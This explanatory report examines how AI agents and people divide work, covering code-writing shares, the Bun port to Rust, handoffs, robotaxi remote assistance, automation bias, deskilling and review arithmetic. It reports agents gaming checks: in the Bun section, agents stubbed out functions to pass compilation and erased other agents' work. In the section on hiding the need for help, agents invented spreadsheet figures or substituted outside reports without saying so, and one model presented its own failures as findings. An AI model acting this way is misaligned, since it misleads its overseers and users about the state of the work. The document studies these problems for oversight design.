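These figures are compatible because they measure different parts of the work. Suppose an engineer decides that a search function is too slow and asks an agent to fix it. The agent writes 500 lines, and the engineer tells it to handle one case differently. AI did all the work if we count only who wrote the code. But the engineer chose the problem and steered the change, so it still needed a person by Google DeepMind's measure, and AI probably did not lead it by Anthropic's measure of research.

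The share of code that AI writes is a poor estimate of how much of a programmer's job it has taken over. It also doesn't measure how much of the code was worth writing. Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and some of that code would not have existed if people had had to write it.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well. The sessions include many users outside Anthropic, so they show a broader pattern than the company's own figures, but they predate the latest models.

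Agents have also been taking over decisions about what to do. Anthropic's figure of 26% was up from under 1% in February 2026. The company used its own models to rate who led the work, so the level is uncertain, but only a very large rating error could explain the whole rise. In another internal test, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

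People also review what the agents write. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code in 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, and that developers then reviewed it. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, writes that the bottleneck there moved from writing code to reviewing it and fitting it into the product. Review work can grow even while AI takes over more of the other tasks, because agents produce much more code to review.

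### One engineer and half a million lines of code

A person can sometimes supervise far more work than anyone could read. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a popular toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been crashing it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a small team would have needed a year to port the 535,496 lines of Zig. With a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, the port took 11 days in May 2026. Up to 64 agents worked at once. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for mistakes in the code without seeing the writer's reasoning.

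While the agents wrote the code, Sumner did the following:

- Decided that the port was worth trying, that it should happen all at once, and that the new program should copy the structure of the old one so that the team could still maintain it.
- Spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and read through the resulting guide.
- Tried the procedure on 3 files before running it on all 1,448.
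- Read the agents' output for most of the 11 days, and changed their instructions when something went wrong instead of correcting the code by hand.
- Stopped the agents from interfering with one another. Two minutes into the full run, some were using commands that hid or erased other agents' unsaved work, so Sumner banned those commands.
- Limited the memory and processing power that the tests could use, although the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.
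- Decided when the result was good enough to adopt.

The port added more than a million lines of code, which was too much to read in full. At 500 lines an hour, reading it all would take more than 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

Sumner could do without it because most mistakes showed up automatically. The old program defined what the new one should do, so nobody had to work out the requirements. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a working program, listed about 16,000 errors, and the agents divided them up. Bun also had a test suite with about a million checks. The tests were in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version without changes. Within two days of the first full run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23.

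Someone still had to notice when agents passed automatic checks in the wrong way. When Sumner told the agents to get the code to compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify the workarounds. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to reject any code that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. The reviewing agents also caught mistakes that the compiler missed, including one that would have made the program release the same memory twice.

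Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product. But the Rust version is in wide use through Claude Code, which has run on it since 17 June. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026), a programmer who examined a copy of Claude Code, found signs that it contained a version of Bun not yet released to the public.

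The port shows how much an agent workforce can do under unusually good conditions. Sumner wrote the original program and had once ported part of it by hand from another language. Most work has no earlier version to copy and has far fewer tests. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode, which measures whether a change is good enough to add to a real open-source project. The wholesaler can check automatically that its accounts balance, but not that the clerk has given a supplier the right explanation for a missing pallet.

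### How quickly the residual tasks are shrinking

On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent failed 97.5% of projects in October 2025, 84.2% in July 2026 and 58.7% in November 2026. The failure rate fell by 14% in the first nine months and by 30% in the next four. Part of the earlier fall came from better tools and larger budgets, but a plan that assumes agents will be no more capable in a year is likely to be wrong.

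Human work is shrinking fastest on tasks with clear requirements and results that a machine can check, as in the Bun port. People have kept work that depends on taste or on noticing that a result makes no sense for longer, as Epoch's cluttered chart and misread experiment suggest. People still choose most of the goals, but Anthropic's research figures suggest that this is changing within months, so it would be a mistake to assume that planning will always be human work.

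Responsibility and long-term relationships are harder to assess because none of these tests measures them. Their absence from the scores is not evidence that people will keep these parts of their jobs. The reasons to expect that people will are law, contracts and what customers want, which better scores on freelance projects don't directly change.

A single task may pass from a person to an agent suddenly. When an agent's work meets 65% of an employer's requirements, a person may still have to find and repair every mistake. Once the agent reliably meets all the requirements, the employer can hand the task over. This has already happened with basic chart-making at Epoch, which now partly automates it in its daily work. Hong and colleagues removed the task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt.

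## Passing work between agents and people

An agent that can't finish a task has to pass it to a person, and a person who gives work to an agent has to include the information it needs. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes a handoff between medical staff as a transfer of information and accountability. Handoffs between agents and people have to transfer both too. A person who takes over a case without the information has to work out from the beginning what the agent has already done, and if the information is passed on without the accountability, nobody may take responsibility for the case.

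### The stages of a handoff

Suppose a pipe bursts under a homeowner's kitchen sink, and the repairs will cost $9,000. The insurance policy covers sudden leaks but not slow ones. The insurer's AI agent collects photos, the plumber's invoice and a repair quote, and it can pay up to $5,000 without approval. The plumber wrote on the invoice that the pipe burst that morning, but one photo shows dark stains that could mean it had leaked for months.

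The agent first has to notice that it needs help. A program can easily compare a $9,000 quote with the limit, but the stains are harder to spot. If the quote were $4,000 and the agent overlooked the stains, it would pay a claim that the policy might not cover, and nobody would know there had been a decision to make.

The agent then has to choose the right person, in this case an adjuster who understands water damage and is authorized to approve $9,000. If the claim goes to whoever is free, that person may read the whole file, find that they can't decide the claim, and send it on. The homeowner then waits longer, and the insurer pays two people to read the same file.

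The adjuster needs five things from the agent.

| What the agent passes on | In this claim | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Decide whether the leak was sudden, and get the homeowner running water by the weekend | The adjuster settles the question of cover but leaves the family without water |
| State | The agent has booked a drying company and promised an answer by Friday | The adjuster books a second company or misses the deadline |
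| Evidence | The original photos, invoice and quote | The adjuster has to rely on the agent's reading of the stains |
| Doubts | The stains may date from an earlier leak that the insurer already paid for | The summary looks settled, so the adjuster doesn't check the old claim |
| Authority | The adjuster now decides, and the agent pays nothing until then | The agent pays $5,000 while the adjuster is still investigating |

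Finally, the adjuster has to confirm that they have taken the case and restate what they need to decide. Otherwise the agent's records may show a completed handoff while the claim sits in the inbox of someone on holiday. Restating the decision also exposes misunderstandings, such as the adjuster thinking they only have to approve the amount.

Sending the decision back to the agent is another handoff. If the adjuster just writes "approved", the agent might pay this claim and also treat stains as harmless in later ones. The adjuster should therefore say what the approval covers and why.

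### How automation changes the cases people receive

Agents usually take the easy cases, so the ones they pass on are harder than the average case used to be. In an example with invented figures, the insurer's staff take 70 simple calls of 4 minutes each and 30 difficult calls of 14 minutes each. The insurer then gives the simple calls to an agent.

| | Calls that people take | Total minutes | Average minutes per call |
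|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 700 | 7 |
| The agent handles all 70 simple calls | 30 | 420 | 14 |
| The agent fails on 7 of them | 37 | 490 | 13.2 |

Automating 70% of the calls cuts human time by only 40% and doubles the average length of the calls that people still handle. In the last row, seven of the 70 automated callers come back to a person, who needs 10 minutes for each because the caller has to explain the problem again and the person has to correct what the agent did. This reduces the saving to 30%. If 28 of the 70 came back, there would be no saving.

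A better handoff recovers some of this time. If the agent passed on a good account of each failed call and the person needed only 6 minutes, the saving would be 34%. An insurer that cut its staff by 70% because the agent took 70% of the calls would have less than half the people it needed. It would also have to change its targets, because staff who used to meet a seven-minute target would all miss it now, even if they worked just as well.

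The remaining calls may also need more skill. New staff used to learn on the simple calls, and experienced staff could use them to recover from difficult ones. The insurer may therefore have to pay more per hour, train beginners in another way, or allow more breaks, any of which would reduce the saving further.

### What a fixed format did for hospital handoffs

Doctors pass patients to one another at every shift change. The doctor who takes over at night is responsible for more patients, does not know most of them, and has fewer senior colleagues to ask. A person who receives an agent's hardest cases is in a similar position.

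Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested a standard handoff format called I-PASS in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014). The letters stand for the five parts of a handoff: how severe the illness is, a summary of the patient, the actions still to take, what could go wrong and how to respond, and a synthesis, in which the doctor taking over sums up what they have heard to confirm receipt. According to The Hospitalist, nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada introduced I-PASS between 2011 and 2013.

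| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that staff could not have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The study covered 10,740 admissions. Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, although the fall in errors was statistically significant at only six of the nine sites. Spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

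The study's main weakness is that it compared hospitals before and after the change, without random assignment or a control group over the same period, as the company Soon points out in *Does a Structured Handover Actually Reduce Errors?* (2026). If the later patients had been healthier, harm that staff could not have prevented should also have fallen, but it barely changed. This makes it more likely that I-PASS helped, though other improvements in care at the time could explain part of the result.

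Later studies give more mixed results. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handoffs. Eight of nine handoff elements had improved 18 months after the intervention, but readmissions and complications did not change significantly. Complete notes therefore do not prove better patient outcomes, although a study of this size could miss a small effect on rare complications.

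Hospitals also struggle to get staff to follow the format. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* describes a 2016 study in which an electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. AI agents should follow the format well, since software can block a case from being sent until every field is filled. But an agent can fill a field with plausible text when it lacks the answer, so the insurer should require a link to the photo or invoice behind each statement.

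### Robotaxis that ask for help

Robotaxis provide some of the best public information on machines that ask people for help. When a car is unsure what to do, it can send a question and pictures to a remote assistant in an office. Companies including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, described these arrangements in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026.

| Company | What a remote assistant can do |
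|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph |

Waymo staff also have a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February they had used it only in training. In all four companies' normal operations, the software still does the driving and can reject unsafe advice. An Aurora lorry that gets no answer should pull over safely by itself.

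Choosing the right person is partly automatic. According to Waymo's letter, its software sends each request to an available assistant with a certificate for that type of question. Assistants retrain every six months, and anyone who makes a mistake loses their certificate until they complete more training. A US team handles the most complex cases, such as collisions. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in California, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

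Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", and that the car resolves most of its questions itself before anyone replies. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American office, and 250 milliseconds to or from the Philippines, where about half the assistants work. The extra delay matters little when the car is stopped, because a person takes far longer than that to read the question.

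Nobody outside the companies knows how often assistants help. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey asked refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Some people try to infer the answer from staffing. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles each. Human Progress takes this as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without asking for help.

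That ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because requests can be very short. Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week, and seventy assistants on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week. If each request took 30 seconds, they could answer up to 1.4 million a week, or 3.5 per ride. The true number is probably much lower, since the assistants need spare time to answer quickly. The ratio still rules out continuous remote driving, which would need roughly one person for every moving car.

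### A wrong answer to a good question

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. Nobody was hurt. This is the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

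The car had detected the problem, stopped in time and sent a clear question, but the assistant's wrong answer led it to pass the bus. Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether the assistant had an American driving licence or saw an outdated picture. The assistant was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain this mistake. Human drivers at the scene did no better, since five other vehicles also passed the bus.

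A firm can reduce this risk by asking for more than a yes-or-no answer. The car could have asked the assistant to mark the stop arms in the picture, or sent the question to another assistant because its own cameras suggested a different answer. The insurer could require its adjuster to record what caused the stains before the agent pays the $9,000.

Waymo's car could wait for an answer, but a driver who has to take back control of a moving car may not have that option. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take over from the automation. At 70 mph, a car travels about half a mile in 26 seconds. A system that relies on such a handoff has to allow for the slowest drivers or be able to stop safely without them.

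### When many machines ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but requests began to arrive faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the traffic jams.

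Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator a fuller account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve it in the rest. The total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, so it overstates how many cars were waiting for an answer about a dark signal.

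Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's own account supports this, since most cars could drive on once they had an answer. But the software had also created the demand by sending similar questions from many cars. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others. Staff might then have to move one car before they could free another, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

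The insurer would face the same problem if a cold spell burst pipes across a city. Suppose its adjusters can settle 40 claims an hour and normally receive 30 an hour from the agent. If they receive 120 an hour instead, the backlog grows by 80 an hour. After three hours, 240 claims are waiting, and the newest will wait six hours. The insurer could not predict this backlog from a yearly average.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need to send fewer questions. The insurer could similarly tell its agent about the cold spell, so that adjusters decide once how to treat a common kind of damage instead of answering the same question 100 times.

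Regulators have begun to set limits on response times too. In April, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules that require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. When officials close off an emergency area, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. Companies must also report when their vehicles become stuck, which may give the public some of the information the companies refused to give Markey.

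### What software agents ask for

Software agents can also stop and ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped working and why people interrupted it. The sample contained 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns (the work between one user message and the next). The table shows the most common reasons.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
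|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add missing technical context or correct it | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
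| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 11% of the agent's stops were requests for approval. Many of the others were for information or access that the user could have supplied at the start, and missing context was also the main reason people interrupted. Giving the agent more context and access before it begins could therefore prevent some handoffs back to people. The insurer could tell its agent how to treat signs of old damage and whom to ask about them.

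Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and did so more often than people interrupted it. This suggests it has some ability to recognise its own uncertainty. But Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The data also don't show how often it should have asked and didn't. Claude itself classified the sessions. Most involved programming, where tests can expose many mistakes.

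People changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. In about 20% of sessions, new users let it act without approving each step, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced routine approvals with interruptions when something looked wrong, although they may also have given the agent harder work.

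### Agents that hide the need for help

An agent that covers up a problem doesn't hand the work over to a person. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared 48 freelancers with four agent set-ups on 16 tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. They recorded each worker's computer actions and grouped them into steps.

Agents needed 88% less time than people but succeeded much less often. In one task, an agent could not read the figures in scanned bills, so it entered plausible invented numbers in a spreadsheet without saying so. In another, an agent had trouble with a user's company reports, so it used reports it found online instead. If the insurer's agent did something similar with the plumber's invoice, the adjuster would receive a complete file with no sign of a problem.

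These agents used models from 2024 and 2025. Current models are much more capable, but the problem remains. In Epoch's recent test, GPT-6 Astra presented failures caused by its own settings as an important finding.

Wang and colleagues also tried dividing a task at the step where an agent got stuck. The agent Manus had failed at a data analysis because it could not navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, Manus did the analysis correctly, and together they finished 68.7% faster than a person working alone. This is only one example, but it shows that a firm may need to take back only one step rather than the whole task.

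The freelancers could use AI tools too. Those who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who gave it the whole task worked 17.7% slower, largely because they spent time checking and repairing the results. The freelancers were not randomly assigned to these groups, and Wang and colleagues suspect that less skilled people were more likely to hand over the whole task. The comparison therefore doesn't show that any given worker would save time by using AI for single steps instead of whole tasks.

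### When an agent should stop

A firm can't rely on an agent to notice every problem, so it needs rules for when the agent must stop. The simplest is a fixed limit on money, time or the number of attempts, such as the insurer's $5,000 limit. Such a limit doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, and anyone can check whether the agent kept to it. But the size of a claim is a poor guide to its difficulty. Adjusters will spend time on large claims that are clear, while a doubtful $4,000 claim goes through without review. An agent could also stay under the limit by splitting one payment into two, so the limit should apply to the whole claim.

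The agent's own uncertainty is a better guide to which cases are difficult. As with the clerk's check on payments, the agent should ask for a review when the expected loss without one exceeds the cost of the review. If a review costs $10 and a wrong decision costs the insurer an average of $500, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error is above 2%, assuming the adjuster would correct the mistake. This works only if the agent estimates that chance accurately. If it estimates 1% when the chance is 5%, the insurer saves $10 per case by skipping the review but loses an average of $25 to mistakes. The rule also misses invented evidence, because an agent that makes up an invoice may report no uncertainty about it.

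An agent that stops before irreversible actions limits the damage it can do when it is confident but wrong. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in a sample of almost a million were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a task with 100 actions would include an average of 0.8 irreversible ones, so an agent could still stop in a large share of its tasks. The firm also has to decide in advance what counts as irreversible. The insurer can correct a refusal letter the next day, but the correction comes too late if the homeowner has already cancelled the repairs because of the letter.

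Random samples can reveal mistakes that all these rules miss, since every case has a chance of selection. They do much less to protect any particular customer. If an adjuster reviews 2% of finished claims, about 98% of the mistakes go unseen. Small samples can also be falsely reassuring. When 1% of claims are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no mistakes.

The insurer can combine these rules. It might keep the $5,000 limit, require approval before any refusal, and let the agent ask about other doubtful claims. It could then check a sample of the claims the agent was sure about. If the agent's decisions were wrong on 5% of those, it would have to ask more often, and the insurer would need enough adjusters to answer.

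It also has to decide what the agent does while it waits. A robotaxi can usually stop safely, but it can block a street. For the homeowner, every day of waiting could make the water damage worse, so the insurer could let the agent pay for an emergency plumber and drying equipment immediately and leave the question of the stains to the adjuster.

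## Oversight as the work left to people

As the insurer's agent settles more claims by itself, the adjusters settle fewer and spend more of the day checking the agent's decisions and handling the claims it passes on. This work takes the same knowledge as settling claims, though it may look like the easy part of the old job, and it gives adjusters less practice at settling claims themselves.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

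Engineers met this problem in factories and aircraft long before AI agents existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, yet leave those operators every task the designers couldn't automate. The operators usually have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it isn't working.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. When an experienced operator changes a setting, the process moves smoothly to its new level after a few actions. A beginner overcorrects, and the process swings above and below the target. An operator who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner. Operators are also most likely to have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than average.

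Watching is also difficult because the computer was installed to control the process better than the operator did, and it may weigh more factors than anyone can follow at that speed. If so, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that if people must check the details, the computer has to work at a pace and by a method they can follow, even if this is less efficient. The insurer might similarly want its agent to apply the policy clause by clause, even if a less transparent method got slightly more claims right.

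The most reliable systems may therefore need the most investment in training people. An agent that makes ten mistakes a year, rather than ten a day, gives its reviewers almost no practice at catching them.

Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument, with few measurements, and it concerns machines that run continuously. An adjuster can usually put a claim aside for an hour, which a pilot can't do with an aircraft. How far the argument applies to AI agents depends on whether the problem is fading vigilance, automation bias, loss of situational awareness or loss of skill.

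### Vigilance, automation bias and situational awareness

People are poor at watching for things that rarely happen. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps for two hours and report the occasional double step. They noticed about 85% of the double steps in the first half-hour and less than 75% in each later half-hour. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's work for the claim that nobody can keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. These figures don't support so strong a claim, since people still noticed most of the double steps. But a reviewer whose catch rate fell from 85% to 75% would miss two-thirds more errors.

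An adjuster who opens a new claim every few minutes has more to do than someone watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply. The insurer can test this by comparing the share of errors that adjusters catch early in a session with the share they catch late. It can't keep them attentive by making them fill in a form for each claim, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, as Bainbridge notes.

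Automation bias can affect a reviewer who is fully alert. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. One randomly chosen group received correct advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The group given correct advice scored about 85%, and the other group scored about 73%.

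Part of that gap may come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice, because the trial had no group that worked without advice. The trial was also small and used written cases. Still, training in the risks did not fully protect these doctors from bad advice. Software can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem, as in the mammography experiment where readers missed cancers that the software had not marked.

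Situational awareness means knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge describes operators of manually controlled plants who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency doesn't have that time. The slow takeovers in the simulator experiment on self-driving cars may understate the problem, because a driver can take the wheel before understanding the traffic.

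Neither case shows how long an office worker would need. But an adjuster who stops an agent halfway through 300 related payments has to find out which ones it has sent, which it has promised and which depend on one another. A good handoff shortens this work but does not eliminate it. If a failure leaves a person too little time to respond, Bainbridge recommends shutting the process down automatically where that is safe and cheap. Otherwise the response has to be automatic. If that is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the system.

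### Whether endoscopists lose skill when they use AI

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it.

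The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists who did them had each already done more than 2,000. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before the AI arrived and 22.4% of those after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

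The study compared two periods without random assignment, which makes other explanations harder to dismiss. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the result hardly changed, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come. The largest falls were at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high by chance.

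Another doubt comes from the examinations with the AI on, in which endoscopists found adenomas 25.3% of the time. That is also below the 28.4% from before they had the AI, although the difference could be due to chance. If the AI helped and the patients were similar, the rate should have risen. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or perhaps endoscopists had become less careful in every examination.

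Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without it. Attention could recover much faster than a lost skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of what happens after AI is taken away. The trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The trial counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

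| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once people stop using AI. That would explain why the two studies differ, but the Norwegian study could also have missed a decline. For experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss.

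*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. That is too little evidence to assume deskilling will happen, but it is a reason to measure it. The insurer could give each adjuster a few claims a month without the agent's answer and track how well the adjusters do. This would also give them some of the practice Bainbridge had in mind when she suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift.

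### How many errors pass the reviewers

Even a skilled and attentive reviewer has only so many hours. Two formulas give the time that full review takes and the number of errors that get through:

review hours = decisions × seconds per review / 3,600

errors that pass = decisions × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

In an illustrative example, the insurer's agent makes 600 decisions a day and gets 2% of them wrong. Adjusters spend 90 seconds reviewing each decision and catch 80% of the errors. The reviews take 15 hours a day, so two people each spend seven and a half hours on them. They miss an average of 2.4 of the 12 errors each day. The table shows what happens when the agent becomes ten times faster and the insurer gives it ten times as many decisions.

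| Arrangement | Decisions a day | Review hours | Errors made | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, full review | 600 | 15 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Faster agent, full review | 6,000 | 150 | 120 | 24 |
| Faster agent, two people check a random tenth | 6,000 | 15 | 120 | 110.4 |
| Faster agent, two people check everything in 9 seconds each and catch 20% | 6,000 | 15 | 120 | 96 |
| Faster agent with a tenth of the error rate, two people check a random tenth | 6,000 | 15 | 12 | 11 |

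To keep reviewing everything, the insurer would need 20 reviewers instead of two, and ten times as many errors would still get through. If it keeps two reviewers, who check a random tenth of the work, the number of errors that get through rises about fortyfold. In the last row, the agent is ten times more accurate as well as ten times faster, so it makes no more errors than before, but more than four times as many reach customers. With two reviewers, the error rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.04% to bring the number of errors reaching customers back to 2.4.

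Greater accuracy also makes the reviewers' work more monotonous. At an error rate of 2% and 90 seconds a review, an error comes up about every 75 minutes. At 0.2%, one comes up about every 12.5 hours, which is less than once a working day. If vigilance fades as errors become rarer, the share that adjusters catch will fall below 80%, and the last row of the table is too optimistic.

When an insurer judges its agent, it can consider the number of errors alongside the fact that ten times as many customers get a decision, and some of the errors may be trivial. But if the insurer promises human review, its plan has to include the number of reviewers and the time they will have for each decision.

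### Utah's three stages of review

Utah has approved a plan that cuts human review as an AI system gains experience. In October 2026 the state let a company called Nolla Health use AI to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other treatments for the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review:

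- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
- After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The first stage protects each patient as long as the physician notices any mistake. In the second stage, a patient may start using the wrong cream before anyone looks at the case. This is acceptable when mistakes are easy to correct, and the short list of treatments limits the possible harm. It would be a poor arrangement for a drug that can do serious damage in a day.

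The first two stages also provide limited evidence about the AI. If a physician finds no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, and would have noticed any, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). If all 500 are free of mistakes, it could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60 wrong prescriptions among the next 10,000. The first patients may also differ from later ones, for instance if the service attracts people with simple acne at first and unusual cases as it becomes better known.

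The chance that the weekly sample contains at least one wrong prescription depends on the sample's size. The table shows this chance for three hypothetical sizes.

| Share of prescriptions that are wrong | Sample of 20 | Sample of 50 | Sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, 1% of them wrong, and the physician checks 20. The first wrong prescription would turn up in the sample after about five and a half weeks on average, by which time about 55 patients would have received one. Over a year, however, the physician would check 1,040 prescriptions, and if 10 were wrong, the AI's true error rate would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%.

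A small sample is also slow to reveal a change. Suppose an update to the AI raises the error rate from 1% to 5%. One mistake in a sample of 20 is weak evidence of this, since it happens in almost a fifth of weeks at the old rate. If the company waits for a weekly sample with at least two mistakes, it has a 26% chance of seeing one each week at the new rate, so the average wait is nearly four weeks. It would be safer to treat an update as a new system and return to checking every prescription for a while.

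Some mistakes won't show up in a sample of any size. If a patient forgets to mention an allergy, a physician who reads the same file as the AI will probably approve the same cream. To find such cases, the company has to ask patients later how the treatment went.

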